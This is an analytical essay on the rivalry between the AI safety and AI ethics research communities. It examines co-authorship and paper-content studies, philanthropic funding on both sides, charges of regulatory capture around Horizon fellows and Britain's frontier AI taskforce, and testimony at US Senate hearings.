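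The overall figure is higher than the figure for either community because a link between the two counts once in the overall total but also once in each community's total. Suppose there are 100 links between safety authors, 100 between ethics authors and 40 that cross. Overall, 200 of the 240 links stay inside a community, or 83 per cent. Safety authors take part in 100 internal links and 40 that cross, so their figure is 100 out of 140, or 71 per cent. The figure for ethics authors is the same. Applying this calculation to the two published group figures gives exactly 83.1 per cent.

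The mixed authors, who make up 51 per cent of the network, are a bigger problem. There are 2,328 of them, against 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors. On these definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because it would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. The crossing links must therefore involve mixed authors, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain in their definition of homophily how they assigned them. Their claim, based on the 83.1 per cent figure, that over four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one field or the other is therefore too strong. One could as easily stress that half the people who publish repeatedly on these subjects have used both vocabularies.

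Some of the homophily is also built into the method. Authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share papers, so two people who always publish together will have the same label whatever they think of the other community. To check that the result was not due to chance, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random and recalculated the homophily, which came out far lower. But shuffling removes the built-in resemblance between co-authors along with any real preference for their own community, so the test can't show how much of the homophily comes from each.

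Keywords are a crude way to identify a community. The safety list included "interpretability" and "testing" as well as "existential risk", and the ethics list included "copyright" as well as "racial bias". Someone who makes image classifiers more reliable on unfamiliar pictures could count as a safety author without having any opinion about extinction. People with strong opinions about extinction are probably under-represented, because Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that the latest AI safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts. Preprints were left out because they haven't been peer-reviewed and many turn up again as conference papers.

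### The bridges between them

The other widely repeated result is about how few authors connect the two communities, although the abstract describes it as 5 per cent of papers accounting for more than 85 per cent of the bridging links. Roytburg and Miller linked each safety author to each ethics author by the shortest chain of people who had written papers together, then counted how many chains ran through the best-connected authors. The top 5 per cent of authors, about 230 people, were on 88.1 per cent of the chains, and the top 1 per cent were on 58.0 per cent.

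Almost any network of co-authors has a few prolific people who connect everyone else, and this one would have them even if the dispute had never happened. When the "safety" and "ethics" labels were shuffled, the top 5 per cent of authors were still on 86.4 per cent of the chains. The difference from the result with the real labels is statistically significant but tiny.

The same caution applies to the claim that the bridges are fragile. After Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains running through the top 1 per cent fell to zero in both the real network and the shuffled ones. Many chains remained in the real network, and 81.8 per cent of them ran through the top 5 per cent. These results don't support the conclusion in *Closing the Gap*, by the blogger bradleclerc, that the communities lose all contact.

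A better measure of separation is the share of author pairs that a short chain connects. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics author, modestly below the 21.5 per cent in a network with random labels. The share was 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety authors and 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics authors, which is lower than for the cross-community pairs. On this measure, AI ethics looks more like many small groups with few links to each other or anyone else than like a single closed community.

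Researchers in the two fields mostly write papers with others in their own field, but the 83.1 per cent figure is a shaky measure of how strong that tendency is, and it doesn't explain the cause. Researchers may avoid each other out of dislike, or because they have different training, conferences and funders. Someone who studies hospital algorithms and someone who studies reward hacking might get on well but have no research topic in common.

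### Silence, mostly

To learn whether researchers in the two fields are hostile to each other, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analysed papers from both. The latest version of their study covers 3,555 papers, about half from each field. The ethics papers go back to 2018 and come from FAccT and a similar conference, AIES. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety papers come from an earlier review and the websites of organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

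A language model scored every paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. The first, engagement, measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions. A paper gets 1 if it never mentions the other field as a field, 2 if it cites it in passing, 3 if the other field is a major thread, and 4 if it is the central topic. An ethics paper about training chatbots on human feedback, a standard AI safety topic, still gets 1 if it ignores what AI safety researchers have argued about it.

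The second scale, integration, measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper scores 1 if it stays inside one field or treats the other only as an opponent to discredit. It scores 2 if it borrows a technique from the other field or devotes a paragraph to that field's concerns. It scores 3 if it argues that the two fields' concerns are connected, and 4 if it offers a method or proposal that serves both. The scales are independent, so a polemic can score high on engagement and low on integration.

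Combining the two gives four modes of engagement:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disengagement** | Low | Low | 3,392 | 95.4% |
| **Compartmentalised coexistence** | Low | High | 72 | 2.0% |
| **Critical bridging** | High | High | 59 | 1.7% |
| **Radical confrontation** | High | Low | 32 | 0.9% |

To test the model's scores, people checked 272 of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was initially a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, then rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the checkers had seen the model's reasons. The checkers may have noticed things they had missed, but people also tend to defer to confident explanations, so the initial figures are the fairer test of independent agreement.

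Errors of this size matter most for the small groups. Misclassifying just 1 per cent of the disengaged papers as confrontational would mean 34 errors, more than the 32 papers in the whole confrontational group. The exact counts of 32, 59 and 72 therefore look unreliable, though the broad finding that hardly anyone discusses the other field still looks reliable.

"Disengagement" is also a loaded name for what the model measured. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score doesn't require refusal. An ethics paper proposing a new fairness metric for mortgage decisions, or a safety paper on robot arms, has no particular reason to discuss the other community's concerns. There is also no comparison with other neighbouring fields to show whether low scores are unusual. For example, presumably few cardiology papers discuss the priorities of cancer researchers.

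AI ethics produced 26 confrontational papers (1.48 per cent of the ethics papers) and AI safety produced 6 (0.34 per cent of the safety papers). Safety produced more bridging papers, 38 against 21. This fits the impression that criticism runs mostly from ethics to safety, but part of the difference must come from where each community publishes its arguments. FAccT and AIES publish social criticism alongside technical work. The safety papers are largely technical, and the collection leaves out blog posts and forums such as LessWrong, where people in AI safety discuss their critics. Scott Alexander's defence of AI safety against the charge of being a corporate plot, for example, would not have been counted.

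Even the few papers that crossed between the two communities contained little outright disagreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a model to record each of the 163 papers' positions on the risks and remedies it discussed, 1,254 positions in all. About 71 per cent were endorsements, 26 per cent were endorsements with qualifications, and only 17 positions (1.4 per cent) were rejections. The argument over how to talk about catastrophe appears in only 40 papers over seven years, 26 of them bridging and 14 confrontational.

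### The problems they share

Researchers who ignore each other can still be working on the same thing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the risks they address, using one list of risks drawn from AI ethics and another drawn from AI safety. Disengaged safety papers took 28 per cent of their categories from the ethics lists, and disengaged ethics papers took 17 per cent of theirs from the safety lists. Seven kinds of risk came up often in both fields:

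- **Opaque systems.** Ethics researchers want explanations that a rejected applicant can act on, and safety researchers want to see inside a model in order to monitor and control it.
- **Badly specified systems.** Safety researchers worry that designers misjudge what a system needs to do or can do. Ethics researchers study the biases and misunderstandings that appear once people start using it.
- **Unreliable tests.** Both doubt that the standard benchmarks measure what their makers claim, whether that is fairness or dangerous ability.
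- **Weak governance.** Both complain of missing standards and poor international coordination. Ethics researchers mainly want to establish who is liable, and safety researchers want systems to stay reliable throughout their use.
- **Undisclosed training data.** One field asks whether the data was stolen or abusive, the other what the model has memorised from it.
- **Changing conditions.** When a system meets data unlike what it learned from, safety researchers measure the loss of performance and ethics researchers the loss of fairness.
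- **Deliberate misuse.** This was long a safety topic, but ethics papers now also cover jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions.

The list partly supports Brauner and Chan's argument about shared causes, but a safeguard designed for one purpose can work against another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Weidinger and colleagues' finding that methods for making language models less toxic have also biased them against marginalised groups. They recommend studying such conflicts systematically, since researchers in each field tend to know only their own part of the problem.

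The two fields also meet, and disagree, over the open release of models. The *Noema* essayists used it as their example of where a rule might suit one cause and harm the other. Many of the papers that deal with both fields treat openness as a question of misuse and recommend releasing models in stages. Others discuss who will control AI if only a few companies can run the best models, and a legislator can't fully satisfy both concerns.

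The titles and abstracts in the two collections have become more alike year by year, mostly because safety papers increasingly use language like that of ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this may overstate how much the fields have converged, because researchers in both now use AI tools that make their prose sound alike.

### What papers can't tell us about laws

In research papers, then, the two communities mostly don't engage with each other. Nearly all the attacks described so far appeared in open letters, magazines, interviews and blogs, which neither study covers. If the rivalry affected legislation, it probably did so through those channels, or through hearings and private meetings, rather than through conference papers.

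Co-authorship is a particularly poor guide to influence. *What holds AI safety together*, another co-authorship study, uses the measure to examine the structure of collaboration "rather than influence". A researcher with two papers and a job advising a senator may affect a bill more than the best-connected person in the network. Two people can also support the same bill, or help defeat each other's, without ever having written a paper together.

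Co-authorship data also miss most of the contact between the two communities. For example, Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society co-hosted a workshop to get AI safety researchers talking to people who work on fairness and accountability. Those conversations would appear in a co-authorship study only if participants from both groups later wrote a paper together.

Roytburg and Miller nevertheless argue that the split carries over into policy. They say the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 largely neglected bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics did not deal with catastrophic risk. They give only these two examples and no count of policy documents. The first is an awkward choice because people from both communities contributed to the report, including Yoshua Bengio and Deborah Raji, the critic of AI safety who examined the Uber crash. The report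 was a large collaboration written for governments, but it doesn't appear in Roytburg and Miller's network because it wasn't a conference paper.

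## Grants, government staff and the charge of capture

Donors can reach lawmakers more directly than conference papers do, by paying for a think tank's reports or the salary of an aide who helps draft a bill. People in AI ethics accuse AI safety's donors of doing both, and of causing regulatory capture, in which rule-making comes to serve an industry or a private funder instead of the public. A few years earlier, critics said that technology companies had bought AI ethics.

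### When technology companies paid for AI ethics

The most detailed version of the earlier charge came from Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate student in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. The Intercept published Ochigame's account of the group, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, in December 2019. The lab's director, Joichi Ito, had resigned earlier that year over his financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein. Ito had used a $27 million fund, based at the Media Lab and at Harvard, to pay for AI ethics projects, including the conference that became FAccT. Most of the money came from two technology investors, one of whom sat on Microsoft's board. The fund's first director had previously led Google's public policy on AI.

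Ochigame argues that Silicon Valley promoted "ethical AI" to avoid laws that would restrict its products. Governments can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments to it, or ban some of its uses. Companies can accept the first two. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias. A large company can easily afford such tests, but a small competitor may not. On this view, either side could use a study like *Gender Shades*, as a reason to ban a product or as a guide to fixing it.

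The best-documented case involves a California bail bill. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, with universities and charities as members. Two years later its staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on the bill, which would replace cash bail with risk scores of the kind COMPAS produces. Ochigame and three colleagues objected because their research had led them to oppose risk scores in bail decisions altogether, and they thought a list of technical requirements would make the scores look acceptable. Ito complained in private that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but he kept the Media Lab in it.

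The Partnership maintained that it was a resource for policymakers and did not lobby. After the complaints, its staff added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this an easy concession, because none of the big companies in the Partnership sold bail software. For the same reason, the case doesn't show how far those companies would have gone to protect their own products.

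Facebook's gift to the Technical University of Munich drew similar criticism. In January 2019 the company promised $7.5 million over five years for an AI ethics institute, which Quiñonero Candela called an independent research centre in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (2019). The institute's director, Christoph Lütge, told Times Higher Education in *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019) that he could spend the money on any research he liked under the agreement. He said he would use it for temporary posts, so that nobody's permanent job would depend on pleasing Facebook, and that no Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board. He also saw nothing wrong with a company improving its reputation if the research made algorithms fairer. Virginia Dignum, who had worked with him on guidelines for responsible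 AI, warned universities about "ethics washing", in which companies claim to act ethically to stave off regulation, but said she knew too little about the institute to judge it.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined whether tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies. Forty-nine of the professors had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015. The study could determine the funding of 33 of these, and 19 of the 33 (58 per cent) had taken company money. The number rises to 32 if past jobs and company-funded doctorates are also counted.

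Across all the AI professors in the same study, 48 of the 83 with known funding had taken company money, which is also 58 per cent. The comparison gives no sign that companies singled out ethics. The conflict of interest is still worse in ethics, because ethics professors, unlike professors of computer vision, are expected to judge the companies that fund them. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that researchers who need the money will drift towards questions the donor likes. They do not claim that any company set out to influence its grantees, and they admit that the four elite universities they studied may not be typical.

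Such ties persisted after funding for AI safety began to draw more attention than they did. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, people with ties to the technology industry dominated a closed academic roundtable that Representative Ro Khanna held in February 2024 on AI's effects on workers, education and elections.

### Following the grants

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was for years the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. Many effective altruists have concluded that preventing human extinction is among the best uses of money.

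In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, according to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. A further $42 million in 2021 brought the centre's total funding to more than $100 million, by CSET's account, nearly all of it from these two grants. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the October 2023 investigation that made these grants controversial, lists others. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, received $5.2 million in late 2022. RAND, a much older think tank, received $15.5 million in the spring of 2023, $10 million for biosecurity and $5.5 million for AI. Together these grants total $117.7 million.

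AI ethics groups also have philanthropic funders. The Ford and MacArthur foundations have supported Gebru's DAIR institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. In November 2023, weeks after Politico's investigation, a group of foundations including both pledged more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, which the MacArthur Foundation describes as a five-year, $500 million initiative covering democracy, education, culture, work and security. They planned to start making grants from a shared fund in 2026, while each also gave money directly.

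The label "AI ethics" fits this money only loosely, as the MacArthur Foundation's first $10 million in direct grants shows. AI Now received $2 million for work on national security. The Data & Society Research Institute and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group received $500,000 each, and the Pulitzer Center received $1 million for reporting on AI's effects. The other $6 million went to the Brookings Institution, the London School of Economics, New America and an economics think tank, none of which is strictly part of the AI ethics community.

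Meanwhile, AI safety funding has grown rapidly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about three times the combined value of the five grants above. The growth surprised the organization's leaders, whose *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had warned in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

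| Funder | Purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open Philanthropy** | CSET | 2019 and 2021 | $97m |
| **Open Philanthropy** | Center for AI Safety | 2022 | $5.2m |
| **Open Philanthropy** | RAND, AI and biosecurity | 2023 | $15.5m |
| **Coefficient Giving** | AI safety commitments | 2025 | $351m |
| **Coefficient Giving** | AI safety commitments | 2026, expected | Over $1bn |
| **Foundations including Ford and MacArthur** | AI in the public interest | Pledged November 2023 | Over $200m |
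| **Humanity AI, ten foundations** | Five areas of AI and society | Pledged October 2025, over five years | $500m |

Spread evenly, Humanity AI's pledge comes to $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed three and a half times that to AI safety in 2025 and expected to commit more than ten times as much in 2026. These ratios are rough because a pledge is not yet a grant and some of Coefficient's commitments cover several years, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

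The totals are also a poor measure of who pays to influence lawmakers. Much of the AI safety money goes to technical research, which accounted for $157 million of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, is for a new organisation that studies alignment, or how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. On the other side, the American Civil Liberties Union campaigns on AI with lawyers it already employs, so their work does not appear in a list of AI grants. Some gifts to AI safety are also private. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 guide to donors, relies on Coefficient's public grants and cannot quantify the rest.

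Some of the money is hard to assign to either community. Governments, companies and foundations put an initial $400 million into Current AI, a partnership the MacArthur Foundation helped start. The partnership aims to raise $2.5 billion for open datasets, tools and audits. Its goals include fairness and accountability, but much of the money will fund AI development.

These records show no sign of the shift in donations from AI ethics to AI safety that the displacement claim would predict. The large donors on each side are mostly different people, and donors promised both sides more money in 2025 than in 2023. AI ethics groups have lost ground relative to AI safety, which grew much faster, but this does not mean they lost grants.

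### The Horizon fellows

Politico's investigation was mainly about people, including fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The non-profit finds specialists in AI and biotechnology, gives them about ten weeks of part-time policy training, and pays them to spend a year or two in a government office or think tank. Most earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). This is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay people who work in government. Open Philanthropy set up the scheme and provided nearly $3 million for the first class, in 2022.

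Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators for help with AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Politico found a Horizon fellow in each of their offices, though the one in Young's office worked on biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had just proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to develop advanced AI. Other current and former fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the staff of the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

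Deborah Raji feared that the network would direct lawmakers to speculative dangers and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also objected to licensing, saying that only a few companies could meet the requirements and that licences would therefore entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had ties to both companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board.

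Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, complained that the influence was "all kind of hidden". He added that attention in Congress might be especially scarce because legislators seemed to believe they would get "one shot" at AI before moving on. A law on the wrong risk would then be hard to correct. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought no organisation should pay congressional staff to work on matters in which its funders have an interest. His objection would apply equally to a fellow paid by the Ford Foundation to draft a discrimination bill.

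Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the scheme pursued no policy goals, did not ask applicants what they believed about extinction, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He later told the Chronicle that Horizon turned down donors who wanted to influence specific policies. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. But Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". The document also welcomed ideological diversity.

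Senator Heinrich's office said that he made the decisions and that senior aides supervised the fellow. Senator Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan.

Open Philanthropy's published list of the first class partly supports both accounts. Ten of the 15 fellows went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and only two to Congress. Three had worked at institutes known for research on existential or long-term risk. Another three had backgrounds in AI ethics: one had researched algorithmic fairness, one had worked on bias in AI at the Census Bureau and organised for the campaign group Data for Black Lives, and one had studied AI ethics at the Harvard centre that shared Ito's fund. The fairness researcher joined a project on equity in government technology. The class was not made up entirely of people worried about extinction, but one of the two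 fellows in Congress worked for Heinrich, so even a small scheme could place someone close to an important bill.

Horizon's later funding is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles US tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million, or 39 per cent. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for other donors, so the filings don't show whose it was. Horizon may well have many funders, as Zwetsloot claims, but an outsider can't check how independent they are of one another.

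Horizon's defenders also pointed out that other organisations paid for congressional fellows, and named the American Association for the Advancement of Science. But in December 2023, The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* covered reports that Microsoft, Google and other AI companies were helping to pay for that association's fellows, six of whom worked in Senate offices. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that in June 2026 an industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Congress is short of expertise, which leaves it open to influence from anyone who can pay to provide it.

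Horizon still places fellows in the Senate and in federal departments, and over 90 per cent of its alumni have gone into full-time jobs in policy and government, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Any influence may therefore come more from fellows' later careers than from their one-year placements.

### Britain's taskforce

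In Britain, the people under suspicion worked for the government. In June 2023 the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead a new taskforce on the most capable AI models, with initial funding of £100 million, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In September the taskforce renamed itself the Frontier AI Taskforce, citing the risks from frontier models, and announced an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio.

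The Citizens, an investigative journalism non-profit, looked into the members' backgrounds that autumn. Its *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) calls the group "riddled with conflicts of interest", and Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* gives the main examples. The vice-chair of the board, Matt Clifford, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google had given about $10 million since 2016 to Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. David Krueger, one of the taskforce's expert researchers, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. Another member, Paul Christiano, was working at OpenAI and advising Open Philanthropy when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. The department responsible did not answer the journalists' questions, but the taskforce had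 already said all appointments would follow its usual policy on conflicts of interest.

These ties suggest two kinds of capture, which would affect regulation differently. Clifford's investors might want light regulation, whereas an effective altruist donor might want strict rules for the companies those investors founded. Bengio is a poor example of the first kind, because by then he was publicly calling for government control of the companies that Google's money was supposed to make him favour. The Citizens show that the taskforce recruited from a small circle of people who knew and funded one another, but they identify no decision that a donor or investor changed.

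The taskforce also hired from outside AI safety. The second progress report from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced two senior recruits: Jade Leung, an expert in safety protocols for frontier models, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating their social harms. Still, the taskforce's name and remit were set before these hires, and they favoured people who already studied the most powerful models. Somebody who audits the software used to assess benefit claims would have fitted much more obviously into a taskforce on public-sector algorithms.

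Later appointments have made the corporate version of the charge look stronger. Rishi Sunak, who set up the taskforce as prime minister, applied to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, addressed his application in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025). Clifford joined Anthropic in 2026 as managing director of international affairs. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* treats his move as a sign of American companies' grip on British politics. A job taken in 2025 or 2026 can't show what somebody wanted in 2023, but the prospect of such jobs gives officials a reason to stay on good terms with companies that may employ them, whichever risks those companies talk about.

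### Licensing as a test

The evidence for access is good. Showing that access changed a law is much harder, and showing capture also requires evidence that the change served the funder or the industry. Licensing is a fair test because Raji and Venkatasubramanian both expected the network to do its damage there.

People close to Open Philanthropy promoted licensing. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher whom Politico describes as a well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said he wanted secrecy because the document was unfinished. It denied that that year's grants had affected its recommendations. RAND's chief executive,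 Jason Matheny, also recommended licensing to Congress. He had been the founding director of CSET and had just joined the trust that oversees Anthropic.

Whether licences would have helped the leading companies is less clear than either side suggests. Levine argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. Suppose a licence costs $20 million and only the most powerful models need one. OpenAI would pay and a start-up with a small model would not, as Levine said. But if the start-up later wanted to compete at the top, it would have to find $20 million, which OpenAI would hardly miss. This was Raji's fear. The rule would help small companies, but it would also protect the leaders from any that tried to catch up. The leaders disagreed about licensing too. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark,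 a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it looked "like picking winners".

Congress never enacted the licensing plan. By early 2026 it had passed no meaningful AI regulation, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026). Two members of the House released a bipartisan framework for frontier models in June 2026, but Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that it was still a draft. The billionaire's network that was said to have taken over Washington therefore got very little from Congress.

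Industry lobbying is a simpler explanation for the lack of legislation. Lobbyists and lawmakers gave this explanation in 2024, in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. The industry also had far more to spend than Horizon, which spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision in 15 months.

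Still, the failure of one bill doesn't rule out influence, because a network could also work through the executive branch, which can act without a vote. Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new controls on chip exports and a forthcoming White House action. The head of a think tank has reason to exaggerate its influence when talking to staff, but his claim is more specific than anything Politico found about the fellows.

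The network could also have wasted the time Congress had for AI. AI Now makes this version of the displacement claim about 2023 and extends it to the enforcement of existing laws. Venkatasubramanian's "one shot" remark suggests how that might happen, but Congress did not legislate on catastrophic risk or discrimination.

### The same charge from the right

At first, the charge of capture came mostly from people who wanted stricter rules for technology companies, but people who wanted fewer rules soon made it too. In December 2023, Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* said that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". It called them "TESCREAL", a label that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres had invented for a group of techno-utopian beliefs, including effective altruism and longtermism. The following year, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*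 extended the charge to a report funded by the State Department and to staffing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

By 2025 the charge of capture was coming from the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune's Eva Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces his figures to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and calculated that a small circle of donors had given them more than $1 billion. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor. Another was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose fraud conviction gave critics a reason to mention him. Sacks called the funding "propaganda money". As evidence of its effect,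 he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States.

The size of the sum is plausible, given Coefficient Giving's own figures. The poll doesn't support the rest of the argument, because China and the United States differ in far more than their exposure to effective altruism. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement and sympathises with it, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the dangers the donors talk about. If the donors had created the public's fears, those fears would probably resemble the donors' own. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported non-partisan work to manage AI's risks and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concern.

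The Horizon fellows came under attack again, this time over China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that two fellows had worked on export controls for advanced chips, a policy many effective altruists favour. Another had worked for Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, who introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones when buying such chips. Senators had added the bill to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped to write it. Horizon repeated that host offices decided what fellows worked on. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which did not suggest a partisan operation.

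The two versions of the charge concern the same donors but have little else in common. Raji and Venkatasubramanian feared that the donors' money would protect AI companies from rules on the harms they were already causing, while Sacks complained that it was creating demand for rules that would slow those companies down. A donor could in principle do both by supporting a law that burdened OpenAI and kept its rivals out, but no such law had passed when Sacks was writing.

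Sacks's attack is some of the better evidence for the obstruction claim, though it is still thin. The Examiner reused Stretton's conflict-of-interest quotation from Politico, and Spiked took its vocabulary from Gebru, so opponents of regulation borrowed from people who wanted more oversight. But Sacks already opposed regulation and saw AI as a race with China. He drew on Weiss-Blatt's figures, and would have had reason to attack these donors even if nobody in AI ethics had criticised them.

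## What witnesses told the US Congress

Suresh Venkatasubramanian complained that donors' influence on Congress was hidden. Testimony at hearings, by contrast, is mostly public, so anyone can read which experts a committee invited, what they warned about, and which of their warnings senators took up. Transcripts are good evidence of who had access and how lawmakers talked about AI, but poor evidence of why senators voted as they did or why a bill failed, because a senator may praise a witness and forget the proposal, or take up an idea that a lobbyist suggested the week before.

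Five Senate hearings between March 2023 and September 2024 show how the mix of witnesses varied.

| Hearing | Witnesses | Main dangers they named | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8 March 2023** | Alexandra Reeve Givens, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, Jason Matheny | Discrimination and wrongful decisions; cyber and biological weapons | Tests for bias, transparency, tracking of AI chips |
| **16 May 2023** | Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery, Gary Marcus | Disinformation, manipulation, unreliable systems | Licences, rules for high-risk uses, safety review before release |
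| **25 July 2023** | Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Biological weapons, loss of control | Compulsory testing, licences, recalls |
| **8 November 2023** | Shannon Vallor, Daron Acemoglu, Margaret Hu | Automation, surveillance, threats to rights | Public steering of AI's direction, accountability |
| **17 September 2024** | Helen Toner, William Saunders, David Evan Harris, Margaret Mitchell | Secrecy and weak safeguards inside AI companies | Protection for whistleblowers, outside scrutiny |

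### Two lists of dangers on one panel

The March hearing took place two weeks before the pause letter was published. The transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), records testimony from a critic of AI safety's influence and from one of the people he would later criticise.

Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, described systems that had already failed. Michigan's unemployment office had used one that wrongly flagged up to 40,000 people's claims as fraudulent. Some of those people had their wages garnished or went bankrupt, and the state later paid millions of dollars to victims. In another case, a reporter answered an automated job interview in German, and the program still rated the reporter a 73 per cent match with the company.

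Venkatasubramanian asked Congress for a law covering both government and private companies. Anyone using an automated system that meaningfully affects people's rights, opportunities or access to services would have to test that it works and does not discriminate, and report the results for independent scrutiny. He explained why more data would not be enough, using the example of a company that had trained a hiring program on its own past decisions, which favoured men. The program learned to reject candidates whose CVs suggested they were women, for instance because they had gone to Smith College, and more records of the same decisions would have made this worse.

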